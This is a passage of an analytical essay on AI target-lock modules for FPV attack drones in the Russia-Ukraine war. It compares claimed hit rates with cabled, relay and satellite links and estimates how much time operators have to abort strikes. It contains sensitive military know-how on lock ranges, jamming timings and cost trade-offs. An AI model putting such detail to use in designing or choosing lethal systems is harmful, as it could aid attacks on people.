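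The module costs between $50 and $100, according to CSIS. Velhan puts that at less than 10 per cent of a drone's price, while the manufacturer told Ukrainska Pravda that its products add 10 to 20 per cent. For the Lupynis-10, which sells for about $480, $50 to $100 is 10 to 21 per cent of the price, so the manufacturer's figure seems closer. Either way, the module is cheap enough to put target lock on ordinary expendable drones. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that more than 30 military formations use it.

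ZIR relies more heavily on class recognition. According to CSIS, it automatically detects targets and locks onto them from 1 km away, can operate on its own for up to 3 km, and hits within about 90 cm, including targets moving at 64 km/h. CSIS doesn't report any independent test of these figures. The developers used publicly available data to train the software to identify infantry, trucks, artillery, air defence systems, armoured vehicles, tanks, minivans and "civilian automobiles". Soldiers near the front also drive ordinary cars, which may be why the list includes them, but the category is based on how a vehicle looks, not on who is driving it. CSIS doesn't say whether ZIR's pilot has to approve a target that the software has detected. With VGI-9, the pilot finds the target and the software follows it. ZIR's software also does part of the search, even if the pilot still approves the result.

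The Tyuvik, a light Russian attack drone, entered serial production in 2025. Its developers claim it can strike autonomously after an operator has determined the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

The Fourth Law's second product, TFL-2, drops a bomb instead of crashing the drone into the target. The operator marks the target and starts the attack. The module then determines when to release the bomb, climbs away and hands control back to the operator for the flight home. This planned handback lets the crew recover the drone, but it comes too late to spare the people below.

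### A mark near a car

*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reports that Mex, the pilot who credited such guidance with his 20-kilometre strike, said the system has "its own memory bank" and has been trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects. He added that if he were to "set a pinpoint 2-3 kilometres away from the car" during the approach, the system would adjust to the car.

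The distance is puzzling because a mark 2 or 3 km to one side of a car would be useless, with possibly many other vehicles in between. Mex may have meant that the drone was still 2 or 3 km away when he placed the mark, in which case he may only have been saying that the system can lock on from far away. That distance is greater than the lock distances reported for TFL-1, although CSIS gives 2 km as possible in the best conditions. He may also have meant metres, or there may be a translation error. If he meant a mark slightly beside the car, the software moved the lock from that spot to an object it recognised.

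Moving the lock in this way would be useful because a pilot with a shaky, low-resolution picture may not be able to place a marker precisely on a moving car. When the car is alone in a field, the software only corrects the pilot's aim, and it is fair to say the pilot chose the target.

If two cars stand side by side, one belonging to soldiers and the other to a family, and the pilot's mark lands between them, the software may lock onto the nearer one or the one that looks more like its training images. A different module could attack the other car given the same mark. Because the pilot chose to attack a car in that spot but the software selected which one, this case falls somewhere between ordinary target lock and target self-selection.

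The pilot could still make the final choice if the screen showed what the drone had locked onto and the pilot could reject it before the attack began. With a single switch that both locks and attacks, as in CSIS's accounts of VGI-9 and The Fourth Law's demonstration, the pilot sees the result only after the drone has taken over. Correcting a wrong lock then requires a working link and controls that allow more than small adjustments. Pavlov and Hunder report Ukraine's position that a human must make any decision to strike. In the two-car example, a human decided to strike but did not determine which car the drone would hit.

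### The switch from following to diving

In some fixed-wing designs, control passes again after lock, from the program that follows or circles the target to a different one that steers the final dive. *Autonomous Tracking and Terminal Guidance of Moving Targets for Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Liou and Cheng, 2026) examines this switch in a computer simulation. The simulated aircraft had a 2.4 m wingspan and a camera that could turn to follow the target. It approached a ship, began to circle it at a distance of 500 m and then dived.

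The tracking error was the distance in the picture between the centre of the image and the centre of the ship. It rose briefly when control passed to the diving program, then fell as the camera brought the ship back toward the centre. The ship stayed in view throughout. Vertical errors were noticeably larger than horizontal ones, mainly because the aircraft changed height and pitched. The paper's abstract calls the transition seamless, which fairly describes the outcome but leaves out the brief rise in error at the switch.

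The software's estimate of the ship's position stayed within 8 m of the true position. An error of 8 m hardly matters for a ship 55 m long and 25 m wide, but it could make a drone miss a car. The conditions were also favourable, because the ship moved at a constant velocity across open water, without the shadows and trees that can disrupt a lock on land. Liou and Cheng note that the position estimates depend on continuous visual feedback. FPV drones also fly differently and often have fixed cameras, so the numbers don't apply to them. The simulation still gives a reason to test the moment of transfer separately, because a lock that is stable while the aircraft circles may be less stable when it starts to dive.

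A drone like the Hornet can lose its satellite connection in a steep dive. The operator then loses the video that would show whether the lock had held, possibly just when the lock is most likely to fail.

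## How well target lock works compared with keeping the operator connected

An army that requires the operator to stay connected gives up any improvement in hit rate that target lock would bring. A CSIS study reports that autonomous guidance raises the share of successful attacks from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent with his company's products.

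A crew uses an average of five drones per hit at a 20 per cent hit rate, and 1.25 at 80 per cent. Few commanders would accept using four times as many drones just to keep the ability to call off an attack, so the sources of these hit rates are worth checking.

### What the hit rates count

| Hit rate | Who supplied it | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15% for most manual FPV missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Front-line operators interviewed by CSIS | Mission success, not defined further |
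| 70–80% with autonomous guidance, up from 10–20% | CSIS, which interviewed officials and manufacturers | A hit within a "reasonable radius" |
| 80% with The Fourth Law's products, up from 20% | The company's founder, speaking to the Kyiv Independent about one brigade | Hitting the end target |
| 43% of sorties, manual | Jajcay, counting his own team's sorties | The drone reached the right target, hit it and exploded |

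CSIS says the hit rate improves three to four times. Its ranges give that multiple only if unaided drones hit 20 per cent of the time, since a rise from 10 to 70 per cent would be sevenfold. The gain over highly skilled pilots is smaller, at 1.4 to 2.7 times. Target lock therefore helps an army most when it is short of good pilots. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Jajcay says the standard Ukrainian pilot course takes about five weeks, and a highly proficient pilot can take months to train.

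The study also says that a crew with autonomous guidance often needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is probably the same claim in another form, because a crew with a 12 per cent hit rate needs about eight drones per hit.

The "reasonable radius" makes the comparison harder. According to CSIS, the software will probably reach the tank or trench but may miss its weak spot. A skilled pilot who aims for a tank's engine and hits the track may record a failure, while the same hit under software control would fall within the radius. The difference between hitting the target and hitting its weak spot hardly matters for a trench.

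Azhnyuk called his brigade's results preliminary, and he sells the product. Kate Bondar of CSIS told the same newspaper she suspected that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. Even an honest before-and-after comparison could be misleading. According to CSIS, fitting a guidance module can mean replacing the drone's analogue camera with a digital one, which might account for some of the improvement. A brigade might also save its better drones for its better pilots, or for targets that suit the software.

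The hit rate also depends on which drones are counted. Suppose 80 per cent of drones that lock on hit their target, but a third of those launched never get close enough to lock. The hit rate per launch is then 53 per cent. If a quarter of the drones delivered to the unit can't take off, as in Jajcay's experience, the rate per drone delivered falls to 40 per cent. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the 80 per cent figure, though the rate per drone delivered would matter more to a quartermaster.

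### Checking the claims against a soldier's count

Jajcay's figures are useful because he had no product to sell and explained what he counted. They describe manual flying, so they show how much room there was for improvement but not how well target lock works.

His 43 per cent excludes missions that the team declined because of weather, technical problems or interference. Including them, he puts the success rate at 20 to 30 per cent, which implies that the team declined roughly three to five requests in ten. Most of its sorties were also against targets that another weapon had already struck, which were presumably easier to hit than a moving vehicle. That may help explain why his team's success rate was so much higher than the 10 to 15 per cent that operators gave CSIS. The two estimates for manual pilots differ by a factor of about three to four, as much as the improvement CSIS attributes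 to autonomous guidance.

Enemy jamming, friendly jamming and interference from other drones together disrupted at least 37 per cent of his team's sorties. Assuming these causes didn't overlap, about 63 per cent of sorties had no such problem, and roughly two-thirds of those succeeded. If target lock had prevented every radio failure and otherwise done no better than the pilots, the team's success rate would have been about 68 per cent.

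This is slightly below the 70 to 80 per cent that CSIS reports. To reach that range, the software would also have had to aim better than the pilots, which is possible, since Jajcay says even experienced operators routinely crash into trees and power lines. Looser counting could also explain the difference. The ceiling rises to about 84 per cent if hits include the roughly 10 per cent of sorties in which the drone struck the target but its charge didn't explode.

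A rate of 70 to 80 per cent is therefore believable as a best case, but it assumes that almost no drones lose contact before the pilot has marked a target. The newsletter Trench Art replied to Jajcay that his disillusionment had been justified at the time, but that AI guidance had since largely solved the jamming problem. AI guidance can't have solved his other problems, such as dead batteries and a shortage of drones that could see at night, in a country where winter nights last 14 hours.

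### What users and makers report

Several people who have tried the technology are less enthusiastic than you would expect from the hit rates. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that the technology was "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on the drones used along the front. The drones had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target at 500 m. He said terminal guidance worked normally on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but crews struggled even to get quadcopters within range of a target.

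His remark about 500 m seems to contradict the makers who advertise lock at that distance or further. Both can be right, because pixel lock works without recognising the target. The pilot still has to recognise it, using the same camera's picture sent over a radio link.

Bohdan, an operator whose unit tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech". He said it handled moving targets badly, such as a vehicle driving over uneven ground. A vehicle that bounces and disappears behind bushes is much harder to track than a truck on an open road. His experience therefore doesn't disprove the makers' claims about targets moving at 80 km/h, but a top speed measured on a good road is a poor guide to performance in a field.

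Developers claimed an 80 per cent hit rate in a Forbes report from early 2025, but "Michael", the commander of the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, described mixed results from field tests. Euromaidan Press (2025) concluded in the headline of its summary that human pilots were still better.

There is a similar dispute over the HX-2, an AI-equipped strike drone that the German company Helsing is supplying to Ukraine in the thousands. The German broadcaster DW reported that the newspaper Die Welt had quoted Ukrainian soldiers as saying that many of the drones they tested in 2025 weren't ready to fly or crashed soon after take-off, and that the hit rate was low. Helsing rejected the reports. The complaints concern the whole aircraft, so they are weak evidence of how well target lock itself works, though good guidance doesn't prevent losses at take-off.

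Most of the criticism dates from 2025, and the software has probably improved since. Dmytro Zhluktenko, the former drone operator, called target lock "very useful" in the August 2026 interview relayed by UNIAN. Bohdan Sas, co-founder of the Ukrainian defence company Buntar Aerospace, said there that final lock and guidance are relatively easy to automate.

The Australian Army Research Centre warns that soldiers readily generalise from success with one system, while others with different experiences reach competing conclusions. Both accounts are genuine but incomplete. A unit that attacks parked vehicles through a narrow belt of jamming could report that target lock transformed its results, while one that chases motorcycles between treelines could call it useless. Only a trial with the same crews, kinds of target and jamming, run with and without the lock, would separate the software's effect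 from other factors.

### How far target lock has spread

Russia was the first to use machine vision, which lets a drone memorise an image of its target. The Institute for the Study of War dates this to mid to late 2023, when the Lancet-3, a Russian fixed-wing attack drone, appeared with the technology. The Lancet's target lock reportedly malfunctioned into early 2024, and in one video the drone turned away from its target at the last moment. In February 2024, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said his country would soon have an equivalent, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision in March.

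That year Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, according to CSIS. The purchase amounted to about one drone in 200, based on the study's figure of nearly 2 million, which it describes as "built" in one passage and "contracted" in another. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither army was yet using AI drones at scale.

By late 2025 it was less clear how common target lock was. Pavlov and Hunder reported in November on dozens of systems, some of which were in thousands of drones. But the Institute for the Study of War later estimated that Ukraine produced close to 3 million FPV drones that year and Russia about 2 million. Even 100,000 drones with target lock would have been only about 3 per cent of Ukraine's total. The Kyiv Independent nevertheless described AI as "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, mostly in the form of last-mile targeting. The newspaper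 may have meant that the technology was familiar and widely available, since most drones are unlikely to have had it unless the known purchases were a small part of the total.

Reports from 2026 consistently describe growing use but give few numbers. Trench Art dates large-scale use on short-range quadcopters to 2025 and on fixed-wing mid-range drones to 2026. An expert told UNN that AI targeting appears in practically every video Ukrainian units release of long-range strikes on Russian logistics. Units choose which videos to release, so the videos are better evidence of what the technology can do than of how often it works. "Jack", who programs drones for Ukraine's National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that terminal guidance and vision-based locking exist now but fully independent weapons don't.

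The total number of FPV drones is also growing. Ukraine plans to make at least 3 million in 2026 and Russia 3.5 million, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, citing the Financial Times. Without a count of drones fitted with target lock, it is impossible to tell whether a tenth of them or half now have it.

### Why both armies turned to cable

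While developers worked on machine vision, both armies adopted a much simpler way to counter jamming, connecting drones to their operators by fibre-optic cable. Wire-guided weapons are decades old, and they don't need software that can recognise a difficult target, such as a truck in the shade.

The Institute for the Study of War thinks Russia developed cabled drones alongside machine vision, probably so it wouldn't have to wait for the newer technology to mature. The head of one Ukrainian drone company said in the summer of 2024 that weak guidance algorithms were holding machine vision back. He also said drones had trouble staying connected after launch because Russian jammers were along the front line instead of near the targets. A cable can solve that problem, but target lock can't, because the pilot hasn't found a target yet.

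Russia first used cabled drones at scale in August 2024, after Ukraine's surprise incursion into the Kursk region. The Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* explains that Ukrainian troops there depended on a single road from Sumy to Sudzha. Russian crews therefore knew where the vehicles would come, and the vehicles' jammers couldn't stop the drones. A Ukrainian medic recalled that "our logistics just collapsed". Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, which the Atlantic Council calls unprecedented, and its troops withdrew in March 2025.

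The drones were not the only reason for the defeat, and an army with one supply road is unusually easy to ambush. But Kursk is evidence that cabled drones can be effective against a moving supply column. Ukraine copied them and had approved more than 80 domestic designs by early 2026. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a technology executive and former chair of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre optics had proved "far more effective" than AI-based targeting.

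A fibre-optic cable preserves the pilot's video and control link until impact, so the pilot can steer the drone throughout. It also removes most of the delay. Light travels through 30 km of fibre in about 0.15 milliseconds, so any remaining lag comes from the camera, the electronics and the pilot. CSIS mentions two-to-three-second delays on some radio links as a reason for autonomous guidance against fast vehicles, but a cable-controlled drone need not have those delays.

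Jajcay also describes crews landing a cabled drone beside a road and leaving it there for several hours until a vehicle passes. The drone uses less power because it has no radio transmitter. The pilot gets a long, steady view of the road beforehand, which makes it much easier to judge a target than during a fast descent with a flickering picture.

But live video doesn't guarantee restraint. In a later assessment, the Institute for the Study of War wrote that Russian FPV pilots have attacked obvious civilians so often that people call the practice a "human safari". It added that a United Nations inquiry had concluded that the practice amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

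### What the cable costs

The drone carries its cable and unspools it in flight, so more range means more weight. Some cabled models fly over 30 km, and one used by Ukraine's Birds of Magyar unit reaches about 40 km, according to the Atlantic Council. But their warheads lose much of their effect beyond 15 km, according to Bloomberg, as cited by the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal, presumably because the extra cable leaves less capacity for explosives. A cabled drone's advertised range is therefore longer than the distance at which it can destroy an armoured vehicle.

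The cable also makes a drone harder to handle. A pilot who circles a target or doubles back may tangle it, and a snag on any obstacle can end the flight. Several operators Jajcay knew resisted using cabled drones for these reasons. "Ryshala", a drone officer in the Azov brigade, told 24 Kanal in May 2026 that cabled drones also climb poorly and fly lower and slower than radio drones, which makes them easier to shoot down. He said mobile fire groups destroy a considerable share of them before they reach their targets. Some of the drones that cable saves from jamming are therefore lost to gunfire instead.

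Cabled drones work where hills or buildings block radio. If a radio pilot would lose sight of a target behind a ridge in the last 15 m, a cabled drone may still be able to reach it, provided the pilot can lay the cable over the ridge without snagging it.

Fibre-optic cable also makes drones more expensive. In 2025, Jajcay wrote that a drone with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a radio drone of similar range. Demand from drone makers and data centres has since raised the price of good fibre from around $4 to nearly $30 per kilometre, according to UA.News. Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the Ukrainian drone maker TAF Industries, said the cable for a 30 km drone can cost nearly $1,000.

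A rough calculation shows what this does to the choice between cable and lock. Jajcay put the materials for a radio-drone sortie at about $500. Adding a $100 guidance module makes $600. Replacing the module with fibre at $30 per kilometre gives these totals:

| Drone | Materials per sortie | Hit rate needed to match a locked drone that hits 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Radio drone with target lock | $600 | 40% |
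| Cabled drone, 10 km | $800 | 53% |
| Cabled drone, 30 km | $1,400 | 93% |

The calculation leaves out the spool, the electronics at each end and the smaller warhead, all of which count against the cabled drone. It also leaves out the value of the target, which may be far greater than any of these sums. But it suggests that a cabled drone needs only a moderately better hit rate to pay for itself at 10 km, and would have to hit almost every time at 30 km.

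If locked drones hit 75 per cent of the time, a cabled drone would have to hit every time to compete, even at 10 km. Yet Vivdych reports that 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses are cabled. The shift to cable may have begun before fibre became so expensive, and cable helps in situations where target lock can't. Even so, it is hard to see why a force would choose cable for most of its drones if a $100 module let ordinary radio drones hit three times out of four.

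The National Guard's results are encouraging but don't settle how target lock compares with keeping the operator connected. Its commander, Oleksandr Pivnenko, said in November 2026 that its drone crews had hit more than 316,000 targets since the full-scale invasion and destroyed almost 150,000 of them, according to Interfax-Ukraine. On average, they hit a target every six minutes and destroyed one every 22 minutes in 2025, compared with every three and five minutes in 2026. By those figures, the share of hits that destroyed the target rose from about 27 to 60 per cent.

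Better control in the final metres could have contributed to that rise, since a pilot connected by cable can aim for the weak point that a target lock tends to miss. But the number of crews also grew by 66 per cent, mid-range strikes increased enormously, and the totals cover every kind of drone the crews fly. The figures include hits but not launches, so a hit rate can't be calculated from them.

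Cabled drones have not replaced radio drones everywhere. "Ryshala" estimated that the Russians facing his battalion still used radio drones more often, although cabled ones are hard to count because his side mostly finds them after they have been destroyed or from the cable they leave behind. A report published by the Pulitzer Center, from a Ukrainian brigade's fibre-optic workshop, also describes cabled drones as an additional threat, not a replacement. But analysts at the Chinese investment bank Huatai Securities estimate that drone makers could need 146 million km of fibre in 2026, enough to put 30 km on each of nearly 4.9 million drones, or three-quarters of the two countries' planned FPV production. Unless crews waste a lot of cable, either that forecast is too high or cabled drones are now more common than people at the front realise.

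### Relays, changing frequencies and satellites

A relay drone extends the radio link without a cable. It needs its own crew or autopilot, and if it is lost, every drone that depends on it loses contact. Fixed-wing "motherships" carry FPV drones toward the target before releasing them, which "Ryshala" said can extend the FPVs' range to 50 or 60 km in isolated cases. This saves the FPV's battery, but the pilot's signal still has to cover the whole distance.

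Russia uses a more elaborate way of keeping operators connected to long-range drones. Moroziuk (2026), in *Very difficult to defeat*, reports that drones with live cameras form mesh networks, in which each aircraft passes on data for the others, to strike Kyiv precisely. A mesh can route around a lost drone, so shooting down a single relay won't necessarily cut the link. The link lets an operator control a drone that would otherwise fly a fixed route, and aim it more accurately at a city.

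Changing frequencies helps most on aircraft expensive enough to carry good radios. The V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone that costs about a million dollars, relied on frequency hopping and stronger links when its maker, Shield AI, sent a first batch to Ukraine in 2024. Later that year, it passed a test against seven powerful jammers running at once, according to CSIS. By then it also carried software for navigating without satellite signals, so the test doesn't show that the radio link alone withstood the jamming. The V-BAT is also too expensive to crash into a target such as a truck.

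Satellite links have become the main alternative at longer distances. A Starlink terminal costs about $300, less than a third of the price of the cable for a 30 km drone, and UA.News reports that some manufacturers are switching to Starlink or other wireless links because of the price of fibre. Bloomberg partly credits access to Starlink for Ukraine's mid-range drones, which can strike up to 150 km behind the front. Russian drones often rely on unstable mobile internet, although UNIAN reports that Russia is working on Rassvet, a satellite system with the same purpose as Starlink. A force that uses satellite links depends on whoever operates the satellites, and the connection can still drop as the drone dives.

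### Where a force has a real choice

An army has the most freedom to choose between target lock and a cabled drone when the target is within about 15 km of the crew and is either stationary or following a predictable road. At that distance, a cabled drone can carry a useful warhead, and the fibre is cheap compared with a vehicle. An army that uses target lock there probably wants to save money, has too few skilled pilots or expects the cable to snag. Those can be good reasons, but the army could have kept the operator connected.

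From 15 km to the cable's limit of 30 or 40 km, keeping the operator connected means a weaker warhead and fibre that may cost more than the rest of the drone. Those drawbacks might be acceptable against a large parked vehicle without armour. Against a tank, a heavier radio drone with target lock is probably the better weapon, even if it hits much less often than its maker claims.

Beyond 40 km, the operator depends on a satellite link or relays, both of which can fail in the last few hundred metres. Target lock then serves more as a backup for the connection than as an alternative to it. The force can still choose what happens if the connection drops. An operator may have been able to study a fuel depot or a command post for days before launch, which isn't possible with a convoy.

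Fast vehicles on rough ground are hard to hit at any range. Target lock tends to lose them, pilots flying by radio struggle with delay, and cabled drones are slow and can't turn back. A cabled drone can avoid the chase by waiting beside the road, if the crew knows which road the vehicle will use and can reach it.

Towns are the hardest case. They have more bystanders than open country, so the ability to abort matters more, but their walls, wires and trees also catch cables and block radio signals. CSIS notes that dense urban surroundings often confuse both well-trained operators and recognition software. A commander who can't keep the operator connected in a town can still choose another weapon or decline the attack.

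## How much time and control the operator has after lock

A pilot who locks onto a target 400 to 500 m away, the distance UAS Vision gives for The Fourth Law's module, has roughly 10 to 18 seconds before the drone hits it. If the target sits inside a jamming bubble of 200 to 300 m, the pilot may have no link for the last 5 to 11 of those seconds. These are the times at assumed speeds of 100 and 150 km/h:

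| Stretch of the approach | At 100 km/h | At 150 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Lock at 500 m to impact | 18.0 s | 12.0 s |
| Lock at 400 m to impact | 14.4 s | 9.6 s |
| Edge of a 300 m bubble to impact | 10.8 s | 7.2 s |
| Edge of a 200 m bubble to impact | 7.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Lock at 500 m to edge of a 300 m bubble | 7.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Lock at 400 m to edge of a 300 m bubble | 3.6 s | 2.4 s |

Signal delay, the pilot's reactions and the drone's turn all use up some of this time.

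### Signal delay and steering

A drone at 100 km/h flies 56 to 83 m during the two-to-three-second signal delay that CSIS mentions, so the delay would take up much of the time the operator has after lock.

Measured video delays are far shorter. A contributor to a hobby forum thread, *Latency analog* (2022), puts most analogue systems at about 20 to 35 milliseconds. WARG's *Digital Video Transmission Systems*, a comparison by a student drone team, lists roughly 14 to 40 milliseconds for digital FPV equipment. Video sent over the internet takes longer. *Where does latency in WebRTC video streaming come from?* found that the delay for robots typically totals 150 to 180 milliseconds, mostly from the camera and its connection to the computer. *Analyzing Real-time Video Delivery over Cellular Networks* found that the delay for drones using mobile networks stayed below 300 milliseconds for about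 95 per cent of flight time.

As far as the accounts indicate, nobody was jamming these links. Oscar Liang, in *FPV Drone Latency Explained*, warns that the delay on some digital systems varies with signal quality, so it could be longer at the front. But the CSIS figure of two to three seconds is about a hundred times the usual analogue delay, and a pilot could hardly fly an FPV drone by hand with it. The figure may describe relayed or satellite links, or ordinary links at their worst. For a direct radio link, a tenth of a second seems a fair allowance, including time for the motors, which Liang says can take 50 milliseconds or more to reach full speed.

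Turning away takes longer. A drone that can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity, needs 2.8 seconds to shift its point of impact by 20 m, because the sideways distance is half the acceleration multiplied by the time squared. Forward speed does not change that time, but a faster drone has to start turning further from the target.

How long the pilot needs to notice and decide is much harder to estimate. The closest well-studied situation is a driver taking over from a self-driving car.

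### Drivers who take over from automation

Some cars can drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then sound an alarm for the driver to take control. Researchers usually study this handover in a simulator, with drivers who are busy with something else. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 participants worked on tasks such as a visual search until the car requested a takeover. They then had 4, 8 or 12 seconds, shown as a countdown, before the car stopped driving itself.

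Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on drivers taking over from automated cars. They measure takeover time from the alarm to the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the wheel more than two degrees. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeovers in real cars were faster, averaging 1.14 seconds across 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers.

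Some drivers take much longer than these averages. Complicated surroundings also slow people down. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic.

Drivers react sooner when they have less time, but they drive worse. In a 2013 experiment, participants took an average of 2.10 seconds to react with five seconds' warning and 2.89 seconds with seven. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) notes that the drivers with more time performed better. Even with seven seconds, they had a poor grasp of what was happening around them. Liang and his co-authors found that the time budgets recommended in various studies were on average six seconds longer than the measured takeover times. A driver who takes 2.65 seconds to react should therefore get about 8.65 seconds.

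A drone pilot with average reactions needs 5.6 seconds to abort: 0.1 for delay, 2.7 for noticing and deciding, and 2.8 for turning away. In that time, a drone covers about 155 m at 100 km/h and 235 m at 150 km/h. If the pilot first sees a problem when the drone is closer than that to the target, the abort comes too late even over a perfect link. With CSIS's three-second delay instead of 0.1 seconds, the distances grow to about 235 and 355 m.

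### What carries over to drone pilots

According to *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests*, findings about drivers should also apply to drones, though a drone operator generally has more information to process before taking over.

In one respect, taking over is easier for the pilot of an FPV drone than for a driver, who may be looking at a phone. The pilot was flying by hand until a few seconds ago, is still watching the video and probably has both hands on the controls.

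But a driver gets an alarm, whereas a drone pilot has to notice the problem unprompted. Target-lock software would not normally raise an alarm when a civilian walks up to the truck, and it may not detect that it has drifted to the wrong vehicle. A pilot is also more likely to hesitate, because braking is a sensible response to most surprises on the road, while aborting gives up an attack that may have taken hours to set up. The 2.7 seconds may therefore be too high an estimate for a pilot who already doubts the target and too low for one who expects no problems.

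An experiment with people overseeing drone flights allowed much more time. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants watched 40-second flight videos until a sound told them to take over. The video stopped ten seconds later, and they then had up to seven seconds to choose from a list of actions or reject them all. The experiment was designed to study how people judge moral responsibility, not to find the shortest workable time. However, the seven-second limit was meant to put participants under time pressure, and nothing moved on the screen while they decided. An attack drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 470 m in those 17 seconds, nearly the whole distance from lock to impact.

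People can also miss children who are visible before a strike. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, describes the investigation of a US missile strike that killed children in Kabul in August 2021. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the investigation, confirmed that children were visible in the courtyard two minutes before the launch, but called this "100 percent not obvious". An FPV pilot who locks on from 500 m has about one-seventh of that time.

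FPV pilots also see a much coarser picture. With the camera assumed earlier, a person is about two-thirds of a pixel wide at 300 m and two pixels wide at 100 m. At 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 100 m in 3.6 seconds, less than the 5.6 seconds needed for an abort, so a pilot with a cheap camera may see a bystander only when it is too late to turn the drone away. Movement or a shadow might reveal the person sooner, and a sharper camera certainly would.

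### With and without a working link

Better equipment and training can give the operator more time as long as both radio channels work. A sharper camera shows the problem earlier, and an operator who has practised aborts should hesitate less. Flying more slowly also helps, since the last 500 m take 36 seconds at 50 km/h.

The drone also has to respond properly to the operator's commands, and VGI-9 accepts only small adjustments after lock. If "small" means a five-degree course change, an adjustment made 300 m from the target moves the impact point by about 26 m, but one made at 50 m moves it by only about 4 m. An early adjustment might therefore work as an improvised abort, unless the software steers the drone back to the target. CSIS doesn't say whether it would.

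If the pilot still has video but has lost the control link, a better screen would show a mistake more clearly but wouldn't help the pilot correct it. The video can still show what the drone hit and help investigators afterwards.

If a pilot has lost the video but can still send commands, a second drone watching from above can help. Someone viewing its feed could see a family approaching the truck and tell the pilot to abort. This takes extra seconds and works only if the second drone's video survives the jamming.

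When both channels are gone, the pilot can no longer affect the drone, and flying slowly increases the danger. At 50 km/h, the drone takes nearly 22 seconds to cross the last 300 m instead of 11, which gives people more time to walk into its path while nobody can stop it. A slower approach is a sensible safety measure only if the drone has a reliable link.

The design of the abort command also affects how late the pilot can abort at the edge of the bubble. If the drone breaks off by itself after one button press, the signal only has to arrive before the link fails, and the drone can finish turning inside the bubble. If the pilot has to hold the stick over, the link has to last throughout the turn. Suppose a drone flying at 100 km/h locks on at 500 m and loses its link at 300 m. The pilot has 7.2 seconds of contact. Delay and reaction take 2.8 seconds, so a one-press abort works if the pilot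 sees a reason to abort in the first 4.4 seconds. Steering away by hand takes another 2.8 seconds, which shortens that window to 1.6 seconds. A drone locked on at 400 m and flying at 150 km/h is in contact for only 2.4 seconds, which is too short for an average reaction.

### Attacks that operators called off

Pilots sometimes use the last moments of an attack to spare someone. On 17 June 2025, a drone crew commander from Ukraine's 414th Brigade, known as Magyar's Birds, was flying an FPV drone toward a Russian soldier who raised his hands. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops capture Russian soldier using FPV drone* (2025), the commander broke off the attack and used the drone to escort the man to Ukrainian positions. The brigade, which supplied the account, said it had never taken a prisoner with an FPV drone before.

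A Russian video from December 2025 appears to show something similar. The Week's *Russian drone aborts strike after seeing civilians* (2025) describes a drone turning away at the last second, a man getting out of a yellow car and pointing toward Ukrainian troops, and the drone then hitting an excavator. Russian accounts spread the video widely, and it deserves some suspicion because it suits their purposes so well.

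Both pilots must still have had video and full control, since they kept flying after the abort. Two publicised cases don't show how often pilots break off an attack, and a pilot who has time to abort may not do so. The Russian pilot in Bellini's report had fifteen seconds, about the time a drone takes to fly the last 400 m at 100 km/h, and still hit a civilian on a bicycle.

Air forces have more experience of diverting weapons in flight, which American crews call "shift cold". According to Just Security, it works mainly with laser-guided bombs and missiles, which follow a laser spot that the crew can move. Satellite-guided weapons usually fly to coordinates set before release, so crews typically can't divert them. The crew needs clear live video and has to know how valuable the target is and who might be at the new point of impact. Someone with enough authority has to weigh all this during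 the weapon's fall, which lasts from under 30 seconds to more than a minute.

BBC's *How "shift cold" works* gives an example from the US Department of Defense. On 9 September 2015, a coalition drone had already released a weapon at an Islamic State checkpoint near Shaddadi in Syria when a motorcycle carrying civilians approached. The crew steered the weapon into an empty field. TheBlaze (2014), a partisan American outlet, relayed Israeli military footage in which soldiers discussed aborting a strike 20 seconds before impact. They planned to send the missile to open ground, then one of them warned that people were there too. The missile exploded in an open area seconds later.

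In other cases, civilians appeared and the weapon hit them. U.S. Central Command (2016) reviewed five strikes in Iraq and Syria that had probably killed or injured civilians. In three of them, people entered the target area after the crew had fired. Near Haditha, a car slowed in front of the target vehicles and a motorcycle passed two seconds before impact, too late to divert the weapon. Near Raqqa, a car and a motorcycle entered the target area after release, and the strike probably killed three civilians. U.S. Central Command also described a September 2015 strike near Sinjar. The crew fired at a suspected fighter who had stopped at an intersection, then another vehicle drove up, and two civilians died.

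The summaries don't record whether the crews tried to divert. Armed forces have good reason to publicise successful diversions, so these cases can't show how often diversion works. According to the American manual on close air support, as quoted by Just Security, diversion is "a procedure of last resort" and planners should not offer it to commanders as a way of reducing civilian harm.

An FPV pilot has less time than these crews, but the manoeuvre is easier. A small charge doesn't have to land as far from people as a large bomb, and a quadcopter can climb and fly on, which a falling bomb can't. The pilot may also not need permission, depending on the unit. With a good link and a working abort command, a drone could therefore be easier to call off than a missile.

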